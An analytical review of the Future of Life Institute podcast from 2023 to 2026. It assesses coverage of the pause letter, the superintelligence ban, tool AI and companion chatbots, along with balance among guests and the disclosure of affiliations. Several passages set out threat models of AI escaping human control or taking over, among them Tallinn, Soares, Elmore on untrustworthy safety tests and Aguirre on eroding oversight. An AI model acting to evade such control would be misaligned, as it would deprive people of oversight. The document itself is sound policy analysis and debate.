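FLI published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of machine-made propaganda, mass automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation, and it blamed a race in which companies had reason to neglect safety. FLI also wanted independent audits before training, government tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. Nobody can measure the power of a system before it exists, so FLI suggested using the amount of computation in its training run instead.

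More than 30,000 people signed the letter. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk, who had given FLI its first large donation. Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and Leahy also signed.

Some critics thought FLI had focused on the wrong danger. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, had co-written a paper that the letter cited. She told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters, while AI was already harming people. Timnit Gebru, her former colleague at Google, called the letter sensationalist. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, so the charge that it ignored present harms was a little too strong. But the pause applied only to future systems, so it would not have affected a biased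 hiring program already in use.

Others doubted that a pause would work. Bill Gates said that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where developers should pause, and that an early version had wrongly claimed his company was training GPT-5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had interested Tallinn in the subject, thought six months was far too short and asked for an indefinite halt. No laboratory paused, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

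### How much the podcast discussed a pause

The podcast did not campaign for the letter when it came out. The 23 March episode was a conversation with the poker player Liv Boeree about GPT-4 and games. Lennart Heim followed with two episodes on computing hardware, and the government monitoring he discussed in the second is close to one of FLI's demands. Leahy, who had just signed the letter, appeared twice in April. But FLI's notes for these episodes did not mention the letter, and neither did its notes for any other episode for fifteen weeks. Docker may have recorded some of the episodes earlier. In January, two months before the letter, he and Leahy had already discussed whether anyone could slow AI down.

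Docker's feed carried 34 interviews from 23 March 2023 to the end of June 2024, not counting the series *Imagine A World*. In the episode notes reprinted by Play Podcasts, six of them have a separate heading for a pause, a slowdown or the EU's AI Act.

| Date | Guest | Subject | Length of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, FLI co-founder | What a six-month pause would gain | 6 minutes |
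| 21 July 2023 | Jason Crawford, writer on the history of progress | Slowing down specific technologies | 7 minutes |
| 17 November 2023 | Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy | The EU AI Act | 12 minutes |
| 19 January 2024 | Flo Crivello, founder of the AI company Lindy | Whether anyone can pause AI development | 4 minutes |
| 29 February 2024 | Holly Elmore of PauseAI | A global pause, with objections | The whole episode, 1 hour 36 minutes |
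| 14 March 2024 | Katja Grace of AI Impacts | What AI researchers think of slowing down | 2 minutes |

Excluding Elmore, the chapters devoted to a pause add up to about 20 minutes in fifteen months, which is not much for the institute's best-known campaign. Guests must have mentioned a pause at other moments too.

The list contains two affiliated guests, and FLI identified both. Brakel's episode covered the EU AI Act, on which FLI was lobbying, and EU negotiators reached a deal on it three weeks later. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with Aguirre on the podcast AXRP, cited the pause letter and improvements to the act as his examples of FLI's work. Brakel was therefore speaking about one of FLI's main concerns. He spent about eight minutes on objections to AI policy and fourteen on how much regulation is right. Docker was in the odd position of questioning a colleague about their employer's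 policy, as Conn had been with Perry in 2016.

The podcast's coverage was weak on the letter's opponents. Mitchell, Gebru, Altman and Gates do not appear in the episode lists for these years, and no guest seems to have come on to argue against the letter. Crawford, who writes in favour of technological progress, came nearest. He and Docker discussed safety as a part of progress, the case for slowing particular technologies, and milder remedies for AI risk such as insurance and bug bounties (rewards for finding faults). His starting point differed from FLI's, but someone who prefers insurance to a ban can share much of the institute's worry.

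Robin Hanson was the clearest sceptic among Docker's early guests. Play Podcasts dates his AI episode to 24 November 2022, four months before the letter. They discussed how to measure AI progress, whether the current boom differed from past ones, and when people should begin to worry about safety. Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, gives Hanson's estimate that a fast AI takeoff, in which a system improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending the world. Anyone who accepts that figure has little reason to stop training runs. Docker did not invite Hanson back in 2023 or 2024.

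In the week the letter appeared, Crivello and Anton Troynikov, of the software company Chroma, debated it with the host Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. FLI later released two of Labenz's conversations, one with Crivello and one with Tallinn, as special episodes of its own podcast, but it did not release the debate.

### Jaan Tallinn explains himself

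Docker introduced the Future of Life Institute's *Special* on the letter, naming Tallinn as a co-founder of the institute, and Labenz conducted the interview. Labenz told listeners he hoped the conversation would show that people who want a pause are not "merely Luddites". He also spoke openly about Tallinn's investments in nearly 180 start-ups, including DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture.

Tallinn said he had tried and failed to find holes in Yudkowsky's arguments 14 years earlier. He then decided to use his reputation as a co-founder of Skype to draw attention to them. This led him to help found both FLI and the Cambridge centre whose researchers Conn had interviewed about climate change. He also invested in fundamental AI research to gain access to companies that might build something dangerous, but he kept his stakes small because he didn't want to speed them up.

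This gave listeners the facts they needed to consider two readings of Tallinn's support for a halt. A halt would have set his companies back, so his support looks sincere. But FLI drew its line at GPT-4, so a company that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training and caught up while OpenAI waited.

Like Russell, Tallinn compared people's position to that of chimpanzees, and he expected people to lose control of the future to a smarter machine, whether or not it is conscious. He also thought the technology had become harder to understand. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules, which anybody could read. Later, they trained systems on labelled examples. Now, he said, companies feed systems enormous amounts of data, see what kind of mind comes out, and then try to tame it. He expected taming to work only while the minds are weak. He said that if the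 world can't restrain the largest experiments, "we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction.

Tallinn allowed that the cliff ahead might be a mirage and that progress might level off. Labenz restated the argument approvingly and asked whether Tallinn objected to anything in the restatement. A more skeptical interviewer might have asked how Tallinn could confidently predict extinction if the cliff might not be real. Tallinn might have answered that the prediction depends on progress continuing, which would have made it considerably less alarming.

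### Holly Elmore and the objections to a pause

Elmore's interview was a harder test because Docker conducted it himself. PauseAI, the campaign group she represented, wanted a global pause on the most advanced AI with no end date. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said the basic reason was that companies are developing something they don't know how to control. She argued that people need time to learn how, and may discover that nobody can. She gave the example of a pause limited to models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but did not promise to exempt everything else and was also open to restrictions on hardware and algorithms.

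Early on, Holly Elmore praised FLI, Docker's employer. She said that if FLI had listened to what everyone in the AI safety community was saying, it would never have published the letter, and that this would have been a huge mistake because polls soon showed that the public was ready to hear the message. Docker then asked what kind of pause she meant. Listeners could tell from the podcast's name that he worked for FLI, but he could have mentioned here that the institute had been criticised for the letter as well as praised. On the institute's undated *Holly Elmore* page, she describes founding PauseAI US after the letter, when she saw something useful that nobody was trying. She wanted much more than FLI had asked for, but the institute moved closer to her position in 2025, when it called for a ban on superintelligence.

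Elmore had said that humanity might take as long as a century to make sure AI was safe. Docker asked about the pandemics and climate damage that advanced AI might have helped to prevent in that time. Elmore replied that rushing to build AI was far more dangerous than either, and that an engineered pandemic would most likely come from AI. She said there are many more ways to harm a complicated system than to improve it, so powerful new tools do harm by default until people adapt. Docker doubted that this fitted the history of technology, most of which had made people better off. Elmore answered that the harm usually comes first and the benefit later, as people learn to spot scams and filter spam, and that until now the harm had been small enough to survive, except with weapons.

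He then raised what he called the most common objection, the overhang. Chips, data and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, so when the pause ends developers can suddenly build a much stronger system. If the computing power available for a training run doubled every six months, the first run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it, and researchers would have had no systems in between to learn from.

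Elmore accepted part of this. She said a pause that starts when developers are on the brink of a dangerous system is fragile, since a small improvement could let one of them build it, so it should start early. But she thought the objection wrongly assumed that everything else would go on as before. Data centres buy most of the advanced chips, so manufacturers would make fewer of them, and engineers would take other jobs. If the doubling time stretched to a year, the same pause would end with four times the computing power instead of 16. She said researchers at AI Impacts had looked for overhangs in other technologies and had not really found any.

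Docker followed up by pointing out that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would still want fast chips, and that people would keep inventing better algorithms because they are useful for so many purposes. Elmore admitted that she didn't know the answer on algorithms and wasn't an expert. Her reply gave listeners a fair idea of where her case was weakest.

Elmore's reply about open models was less thorough. Docker had heard people argue that a pause was already impossible because anybody could download existing models and improve them. Elmore called this a defeated attitude and said people in AI safety were not used to thinking about what a government could do if it outlawed something. That may be true, but she didn't explain how a government would find the downloaded copies.

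They also discussed whether safety researchers need the most advanced models to test their methods, as many people at AI companies believe. She found it suspicious that this theory of safety made billions of dollars for the people who held it. She thought that Anthropic sincerely wanted to make AI safe, but that money, reputation and the pleasure of working on impressive machines could still distort its judgement. Abdalla had made a similar point about university funding. These incentives are a reason to check the claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false. She answered the claim more directly by saying that other methods existed, such as the one the researcher David Dalrymple was developing, though she said she couldn't really explain why it was better. Docker wasn't sure he understood it either and hoped to interview Dalrymple, which he did the following January.

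Docker was most sympathetic to the other side when they discussed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. As he described it, the company would test its models and pause if it found them unsafe. He said this sounded plausible, and asked why anyone would stop before seeing a danger. Elmore thought the policy was better than nothing but not binding, and she had little faith in the tests. She compared the approach to clearing a minefield by taking a step and seeing whether anything explodes.

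Throughout the conversation, Docker relayed other people's doubts, including most of the practical ones. He mentioned only briefly that some people don't believe advanced AI would be dangerous at all. Nobody argued for Mitchell's view that the whole emphasis on future catastrophe is a mistake. Two weeks earlier, Docker had interviewed Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice, about social media, elections and what she regards as a false divide between AI ethics and AI safety. Like Mitchell, she cared about present harms, but she wanted to reconcile the two camps.

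### Imagine A World

While the main show focused on risks, FLI released a separate series about positive futures, *Imagine A World*. Guillaume Riesen hosted the series, which had a trailer in August 2023 and eight episodes between 5 September and 17 October. The stories came from the winners of the Worldbuilding Contest that FLI had announced on the podcast the year before. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which humanity had avoided extinction, major wars and climate disaster, and AI was helping to make people happier and more equal.

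The winners disagreed about how this might happen. Mako Yass of Auckland, who won first place with *To Light*, imagined dove-shaped drones delivering a pill that cures most diseases. He also proposed inspections to reveal an AI system's goals before its release. A team in Kenya wrote about digital nations without territory, a few months before the Pacific state of Tuvalu announced that it would recreate itself online as the sea rose. Micah White, a co-creator of Occupy Wall Street, and his partners imagined a world in which randomly chosen citizens make laws and AI lets people talk to animals.

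Two of the more interesting worlds fit poorly with FLI's views. *Core Central*, by a team of seven academics, most of them from Cambridge, puts a single AGI in charge of governing the planet, although FLI campaigns against AI that concentrates power. *Hall of Mirrors*, by Michael Vassar's team, is a dark comedy in which people keep AGI away from practical affairs while weaker AI splits society into groups that can't agree on what is real. Vassar had been president of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with AI risk, so he was already familiar to FLI's circle.

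All the guests had won FLI prizes, which makes them affiliated guests in the strict sense, and the institute told listeners about the prizes in every episode. The notes that Play Podcasts reprints also state that the ideas were not FLI's positions and explain that FLI works on policy advocacy and grants. The main show's notes had nothing similar for Tallinn or Elmore, whose subject was much closer to an FLI campaign. The requests to Riesen's listeners were mild. They could explore the worlds online or subscribe to a newsletter, and storytellers could write to FLI for scientific advice.

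The series' premise still suited the institute. FLI had just asked companies to pause training their largest models, and some people thought it was hostile to technology. Eight hours of pleasant futures countered that impression without anyone having to argue the point. The series could not show how likely those futures were, because the contest had ruled out catastrophe in advance.

### Late 2024: doom, progress and a prize

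By the end of 2024, Docker was again covering a wide range of topics. Nathan Labenz came back on 5 December, this time as a guest, for a survey of AI progress since GPT-4 in an episode lasting three hours and 20 minutes. They talked about coding, medicine, robots, open models and how much people use AI, and the chapter on governance took less than five minutes. Two weeks later Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, explained how it uses AI to decide where to send the money.

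Leahy's interview of 22 November, on why humanity risks extinction from AGI, was much closer to a campaign. He and Docker discussed *The Compendium*, a document about the danger, and spent about the last 13 minutes on what listeners could do. A month earlier, Andrea Miotti had presented *A Narrow Path*, a plan for international control of AI, in an episode that also ended with a chapter on how to help. Neither document was FLI's, but the institute shared the conclusion behind their calls to action.

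It was Leahy's sixth episode with Docker. As Labenz had told listeners in 2023, Tallinn had invested in Leahy's company, and Tallinn said in the same interview that he tried to spend time at its office whenever he was in London. The investment doesn't make Leahy an affiliated guest, since the money was Tallinn's own. But it gave a director of the institute a financial interest in the company of one of the show's most frequent guests, and FLI's notes to Leahy's episodes should have included a short sentence disclosing it.

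Suzy Shepherd appeared on 8 November to discuss *Writing Doom*, her short film about the risks of superintelligence, and talked about humour, concise writing and AI in filmmaking. The film had won the grand prize in Superintelligence Imagined, a contest FLI ran in 2024. The episode notes link to the film but don't mention the prize. A year earlier, *Imagine A World* had stated its guests' prizes in the opening lines.

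FLI was inconsistent about this in other episodes too. In July 2024 Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, discussed "long-view leadership" as chair of The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen. FLI and The Elders had published a joint open letter on that theme in February, but the notes did not mention it. Yet when Steve Omohundro discussed a paper on provably safe AI in October 2023, the notes identified Tegmark as his co-author and as FLI's president. In July 2024 Emilia Javorsky spoke about AI and the concentration of power, and FLI invited listeners to apply for "our" grants on the subject. Tegmark joined Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women for a May 2024 episode on deepfakes, and the notes gave the address of a campaign to ban deepfakes and FLI's proposed amendments to the legislation.

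## The superintelligence ban and the pro-human campaign on the podcast, 2025–2026

In October 2025, FLI's Statement on Superintelligence went much further than its 2023 call for a six-month pause. It demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supports building it. Aguirre said that the technology might arrive within one or two years, and that afterwards "the machines are going to be in charge".

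The Statement drew signatories who had little else in common. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed alongside Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Beatrice Fihn, who had argued on the podcast for a ban on nuclear weapons, also signed, as did Leo Gao of OpenAI. In a poll that accompanied the Statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The wording made agreement easy, because few people would ask for something dangerous before it was proved safe. The poll is weaker evidence of support for a ban that would delay something people wanted.

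The new demand was also harder to apply than the old one. In 2023 FLI had set the limit at GPT-4, an existing system that developers could compare with their own. The Statement calls for a ban on an outcome, superintelligence, so a company could accept it and keep training larger systems on the ground that none is superintelligent yet. To enforce a ban, governments would have to choose a measurable limit well short of superintelligence, and people who agree on the goal may disagree on where to set it.

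In March 2026 FLI organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its five principles are that people should stay in charge of AI, power should not be concentrated in a few hands, AI should not damage the human experience, people should keep their freedom to act, and AI companies should answer for what they do. The declaration repeats the call to ban superintelligence until developers prove it safe. It also demands safety testing before companies release AI products to consumers, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Its supporters include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. By September more than a million people had signed it, compared with just over 30,000 for the pause letter.

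That March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. The agencies and FLI were to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from companion apps.

The wider campaign makes the podcast harder to judge. In 2023 an interview about jobs or children had little to do with the pause letter. By the spring of 2026 FLI had declared positions on both jobs and children, so almost any interview about AI could help the campaign, whether or not Docker meant it to.

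### Soares and Miotti on a ban

FLI did not use the podcast to launch the Statement. The podcast's three episodes in October 2025 covered ways of making AI safer, how AI laboratories became product companies, and whether machines can be creative. On 18 September, the podcast had presented the argument for a ban in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*. Docker interviewed Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

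Soares described modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves, and nobody can read those numbers the way they would read a program. He also argued that people will not get a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures such as bridge collapses, but if the first AI system able to overpower people has the wrong goals, nobody may be left to build a better one. Soares concluded that governments should ban research towards superintelligence, and the last eight minutes or so of the conversation covered why the ban has to be international.

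Soares's argument counters a claim Steven Pinker made on the podcast in 2020, that engineers would test a system thoroughly before trusting it. Soares thinks tests on a system too weak to escape control show little about how a stronger one will behave. But his argument depends on a fairly sharp threshold between the two. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, some will fail in ways that cause limited damage, and people can learn from those failures, as they do with bridges.

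Docker returned to the ban in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 20 February 2026, four months after the Statement. Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, wants a global ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. The requirement that a system can overpower humans is useful because it ties the ban to a danger. The ban would not cover a system that only proved theorems, however clever it was.

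Miotti had presented his earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, on the show in October 2024, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He described the plan as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence. He and Docker spent about ten minutes on monitoring training runs and 20 on what a science of intelligence would involve. Their 2026 conversation was more political, with chapters on lobbying, building awareness among politicians, and the public's role in a race between countries. They kept one technical topic from 2024, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Miotti wants controls on this process as well, because a ban on the finished product might come too late if the last stages went quickly.

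Miotti compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. The comparison works well for lobbying, since cigarette makers spent decades disputing evidence that threatened their sales. It supports a ban less well, because most governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and stopped people from smoking indoors rather than banning cigarettes outright. They also acted on deaths that doctors had already counted, while the harm he fears has not happened. An opponent could agree with him about lobbying and still prefer taxes, tests and liability to a ban.

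The usual practical objection to a ban is that a country that obeys it will fall behind one that cheats. Docker and Miotti presumably discussed this in the nine minutes or so they spent on race dynamics. But their episode has no chapter on objections, unlike several of Docker's 2023 interviews. Docker had raised most of the practical objections with Holly Elmore in 2024, so regular listeners had heard them, but someone who started with the Miotti episode might not have.

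The Future of Life Institute described the episode as including "concrete actions listeners can take", and the links under it included ControlAI's tool for contacting lawmakers, its action page and its job vacancies. In 2017, Conn's guests had asked listeners to write to foreign ministers about nuclear weapons, but these links made contacting politicians easier. FLI named Miotti's organisation in its notes but did not mention that FLI itself had called for a prohibition. Listeners who didn't follow the institute's campaigns could have thought the episode was presenting someone else's idea.

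### Aguirre on tools and replacements

On 11 May 2026, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Docker interviewed Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), about the essay series *A Better Path for AI*. FLI disclosed the tie properly by giving Aguirre's position in the first sentence of the notes, but Docker was still interviewing the head of the organisation that employed him about its main campaign.

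Aguirre described four races among AI companies. The first is for people's attention, as among social media companies. The second is for attachment, through chatbots that people come to depend on emotionally. The third is to automate jobs, and the fourth is to build superintelligence. He argued that these races concentrate power and leave people with less control over their own lives. One of FLI's founders, apparently also Aguirre, had made this point on an earlier episode, complaining of "this mad race between giant corporations". He said that when the founders set up FLI in 2014, people expected general-purpose AI to take decades or centuries.

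As an alternative, Aguirre proposed tools built for a purpose and kept under meaningful human control. A program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist is such a tool, while one that reads the scan, writes the report and orders the treatment is a replacement. The distinction can become unclear when a hospital has a doctor check every report at first, then one in ten, then only those the program marks as uncertain. The software hardly changes, but the doctor gradually loses control. Each step saves money, so a hospital that keeps checking every report will cost more to run than its competitors.

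Aguirre's measures, which include liability for damage, are meant to change those incentives. Suppose an unsupervised system saves a company $10 million a year but has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. If other people bear the damage, the company gains by removing the supervisor. If the company has to pay, its expected loss is $20 million a year, so it does better to keep the supervisor. Liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company could pay, and no court could collect compensation after human extinction. That is a reason for Aguirre's other proposals, which are limits on who can use powerful systems, guardrails outside the system itself, and international cooperation.

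These topics took up most of the hour and a half, including about ten minutes on guardrails and verification and eight on cooperation between countries. Docker and Aguirre also spent seven minutes defining "pro-human" AI, the term FLI had used in its declaration two months before. Plink, another podcast directory, reprints the notes with two links, to Aguirre's essays and to a page titled "What You Can Do".

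Docker had covered the same proposal with an outsider in September 2025. According to the directory Metacast, Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes future technologies, discussed tool AI and d/acc as alternatives to a race towards AGI. D/acc is the idea of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves while keeping control of them decentralised. She and Docker also talked about the trade-offs between safety and speed, which are the hardest part of the proposal to defend. Tool AI under international rules also partly conflicts with d/acc, because the rules need strong authorities, which supporters of d/acc distrust.

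Aguirre has also appeared on other podcasts. On Clearer Thinking, which has no connection with FLI's campaigns, the questions included whether to stop working towards superintelligence completely, how hard a global ban would be to implement, and whether anything that matters needs general intelligence. The last question is a good test of Aguirre's case, because people would give up little under a ban if specialised tools can do nearly everything they want, but a lot if some diseases or scientific problems need a more general system.

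### Javorsky on curing cancer

Emilia Javorsky, who had led FLI's work on autonomous weapons and now runs its Futures Program, addressed that drawback in an essay on AI and cancer. On 16 March 2026 FLI released a reading of the essay, which lasted two hours and 43 minutes, longer than any interview on the podcast that year up to June. Four days later Docker interviewed her about it for 72 minutes.

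Technology executives have promised that AI will cure cancer, and some cite this as a reason to build superintelligence. According to Play Podcasts, Javorsky, a physician and scientist, argued that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence.

Much of the difficulty comes from variation among tumours and within each one. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and a drug kills 99.9 per cent of them. A million survive, and if some of those have a mutation that protects them, the tumour can grow back resistant. To plan for this, a doctor needs samples that show which mutations are present. A more intelligent system could make better use of the samples but would still need them. Clinical trials also take years, partly because researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

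In a half-hour chapter of the essay, Javorsky, a physician at FLI, considers whether AI reaches solutions from first principles or from data. An engineer can calculate the path of a spacecraft from a few physical laws, but nobody has such laws for the human body, so a system has to learn from measurements. Pinker, the podcast's best-known sceptical guest, had made a similar point to Perry in 2020, when he doubted that a system could learn to cure cancer from examples.

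Javorsky's argument weakens the case for hurrying. When Docker asked in 2024 about the benefits that a long pause would delay, Elmore answered mainly that the risk was greater. Javorsky instead argued that the most popular benefit depends less on superintelligence than companies claim, and that existing AI can already help with drug discovery, trials and paperwork.

The limits on intelligence that Javorsky described also create a problem for FLI. If a superintelligence could not cure cancer without slow experiments, the same limits might prevent it from doing some of the things FLI fears, such as designing a perfect pathogen. FLI could answer with Elmore's point that damaging a complicated system is easier than improving it, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Even so, these limits should make forecasts of both cures and catastrophe somewhat less confident.

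Her training makes her more than a spokesperson for FLI, and she had already guest-hosted two episodes on drug discovery. But the podcast gave nearly four hours to one employee's view in a single week in the month of the Declaration, and no one spoke for the researchers who expect much more from AI. FLI described her as one of its directors in the notes to the interview, but gave only her name and a web address for the text in the notes to the essay. FLI asked listeners only to read the essay, although the reading ended with almost half an hour on what researchers, policymakers and funders should do.

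### Johnston and the OpenAI subpoenas

*Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, the episode of 27 November 2025, was the podcast's most direct criticism of a single company that year. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies and had worked on the OpenAI Files, an investigation of OpenAI. He explained how he had borrowed his methods from animal rights campaigns, which learned that a few people can force a large company to change by publicising what it does.

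OpenAI had then subpoenaed Johnston and several other nonprofit critics. A subpoena lets a party to a lawsuit legally demand documents or testimony, even from people who are not involved in the case. OpenAI sent these during its legal fight with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Docker and Johnston spent about 17 minutes discussing the subpoena and Johnston's response to it.

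A subpoena can be a fair request for evidence and still frighten a small organisation, which may have to pay lawyers and reveal its private correspondence. FLI's title treats OpenAI's motive as settled before the conversation starts. Johnston was entitled to argue that OpenAI meant to silence him, and he was well placed to describe the subpoena's effect. Someone from OpenAI, or a lawyer with no stake in the dispute, could have explained whether demands this broad are normal.

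The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not say in its notes whether OpenAI had subpoenaed it too, or whether it had ever given money to the Midas Project. Listeners needed to know both, because a subpoena would have made FLI a party to the dispute it was reporting, and a grant would have made Johnston an affiliated guest. If neither was the case, saying so would have strengthened the episode, because OpenAI was asking about this kind of connection.

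The episode was about who funds OpenAI's critics, so FLI should also have mentioned its tie to Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had given FLI its first large donation in 2015. The gift was ten years old and FLI now refuses money from his AI company, so the tie does not suggest that he influenced the episode.

Johnston and Docker spent the last part of the interview on a wider argument for transparency. When nobody knows how to make a system safe, outsiders at least need to know what a company is building and what its tests have found. They also discussed pricing risk, auditing, and how to measure a company's openness. The argument for transparency doesn't depend on the quarrel with OpenAI and is compatible with both a ban and much lighter rules.

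The episode was one of several interviews about how AI companies behave. In October the journalist Parmy Olson had described how the need for money changed the laboratories' missions. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative discussed protections for employees on 7 November, and FLI added a note that he was not encouraging anyone to break the law. On 12 December another critic, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, talked about competition between companies.

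### Companions and children

Three episodes in 2026 were mainly about AI companions and children. Their dates may help show whether Docker was following FLI's campaign or the news.

| Month | On the podcast | In FLI's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Soares on a ban (18th) | – |
| October 2025 | Nothing mainly about a ban | Statement on Superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Johnston on OpenAI (27th) | – |
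| December 2025 | Adler, partly on chatbots and mental health (12th) | – |
| February 2026 | Miotti on a ban (20th) | – |
| March 2026 | Stein on attachment (5th); Javorsky on cancer (16th, 20th) | Pro-Human AI Declaration; Florida partnership |
| May 2026 | Aguirre on tools (11th); Toscano on the family (26th) | – |
| June 2026 | Boine on addictive design (12th) | – |
| October 2026 | Turkle on artificial intimacy (22nd); Chita-Tegmark on psychology (27th) | Over a million signatures by September |

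Concerns about chatbots were in the news before the campaign. American parents had been suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children since 2024, and the US Federal Trade Commission began to study companion chatbots in September 2025. Adler spent about 12 minutes on chatbots and mental health that December, three months before the Declaration. The podcast would probably have covered the subject by 2026 even without a campaign to support. The campaign better explains how often the subject came up afterwards and which guests discussed it. Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria also spent nearly ten minutes on authenticity and AI companions in April, in an interview about testing AI.

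Zak Stein, who studies child development, gave the fullest explanation of the harm. Children form strong bonds with the people who care for them, through instincts that psychologists call the attachment system. Social media companies compete for attention, but a companion app can compete for attachment by acting like someone who cares. Stein called this attachment hacking. He and Docker also discussed loneliness, the loss of mental skills that people stop practising, and cases in which heavy users lose touch with reality. Two months later on the podcast, Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, described the race for attachment as the second of his races. He may have taken the idea from Stein, or both may have drawn on the same discussion.

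Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies drew on Catholic social teaching to argue that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth. Parents and friends get tired, disagree and sometimes walk away, which teaches a child that other people have needs. A chatbot that never objects may teach the opposite. Toscano also discussed sexualised chatbots, self-harm and smartphones in schools. He came from outside AI research and effective altruism, the background of most of Docker's guests. The Declaration had brought FLI together with church leaders and conservatives two months before his interview, so the campaign may well have led to the invitation.

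Claire Boine gave more attention to the business model. Many companion apps are free to start and charge for extra features, so a company earns more from users who become attached and want the conversation to continue. She also discussed privacy, risks for teenagers and gaps in European and American law, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the episode. FLI had worked to strengthen the EU's AI Act, and Boine was describing what the law still failed to cover.

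FLI does not mention its Florida partnership in its short summaries of the Toscano and Boine episodes. Through the partnership, it was helping to write the form Floridians would use to report harm from the same kind of product, which gave it an interest in the subject beyond general concern. Neither guest worked for FLI, so a listener who knew this might not have trusted them any less, but would have understood better why the podcast kept returning to the subject.

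None of these episodes included someone who makes companion apps or studies people who benefit from them, which was a weakness because the evidence seems to be thin. In an episode that October, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist whom FLI named as a co-founder, discussed the lack of data on how people use companions. According to Apple Podcasts, she also spoke for a few minutes about using AI to practise social skills, which may be the best argument for companions. She thought that psychological research and regulation both had to catch up with the harms, and by asking for more research she at least acknowledged that some facts were missing.

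### Guests with other views

Some of Docker's other guests in these years did not share FLI's position. Ben Goertzel was probably the furthest from it. He helped popularise the term AGI and runs SingularityNET, a project that aims to build AGI and spread control of it over a decentralised network. His interview, *Facing Superintelligence*, came out on 23 May 2025, according to FLI's *Latest Episodes* page. That was five months before the Statement, so Docker could not ask him about it. Aguirre, who disagrees with Goertzel about whether anyone should build AGI soon, had discussed his essay *Keep the Future Human* on the show ten weeks earlier. FLI later offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other media about the essay.

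Docker also interviewed Jeffrey Ding, whom Perry had questioned about Chinese strategy in 2019. In his academic work, Ding argues that countries gain power less by inventing a technology first than by spreading it through their economies. If he is right, a government could stop short of the most advanced AI without losing much, which helps the case for a ban. But his argument also makes the race, on which FLI's warnings rely heavily, less important.

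Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues that people should take seriously the possibility that some AI systems will be conscious and have interests of their own. The Declaration's first principle is keeping humans in charge. Someone can accept both, just as most people think humans may control animals but shouldn't be cruel to them. Sebo's view also raises the question of how much the machines' interests should count if they have any, which a pro-human campaign is unlikely to ask.

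William MacAskill's interview on 14 November 2025, a month after the Statement, lasted over two hours. Perry had talked to him years before about moral uncertainty. This time the subject was *Better Futures*, a series of essays about improving the quality of the future as well as making sure there is one. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 20 per cent of the good it could, the expected result would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 20 per cent, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks extinction very likely would choose different ones, but the example shows why a person could accept FLI's fears and still work on something else.

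MacAskill was especially worried about lock-in, in which people settle a question too early and can't reopen it. This worry can support a ban, because superintelligence might permanently lock one group's values in place. It can also count against one, because an authority strong enough to stop every country from building superintelligence might be hard to remove if it turned out to be wrong. He and Docker also discussed AI rights, making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours and, briefly at the end, whether intelligence is a good bet at all.

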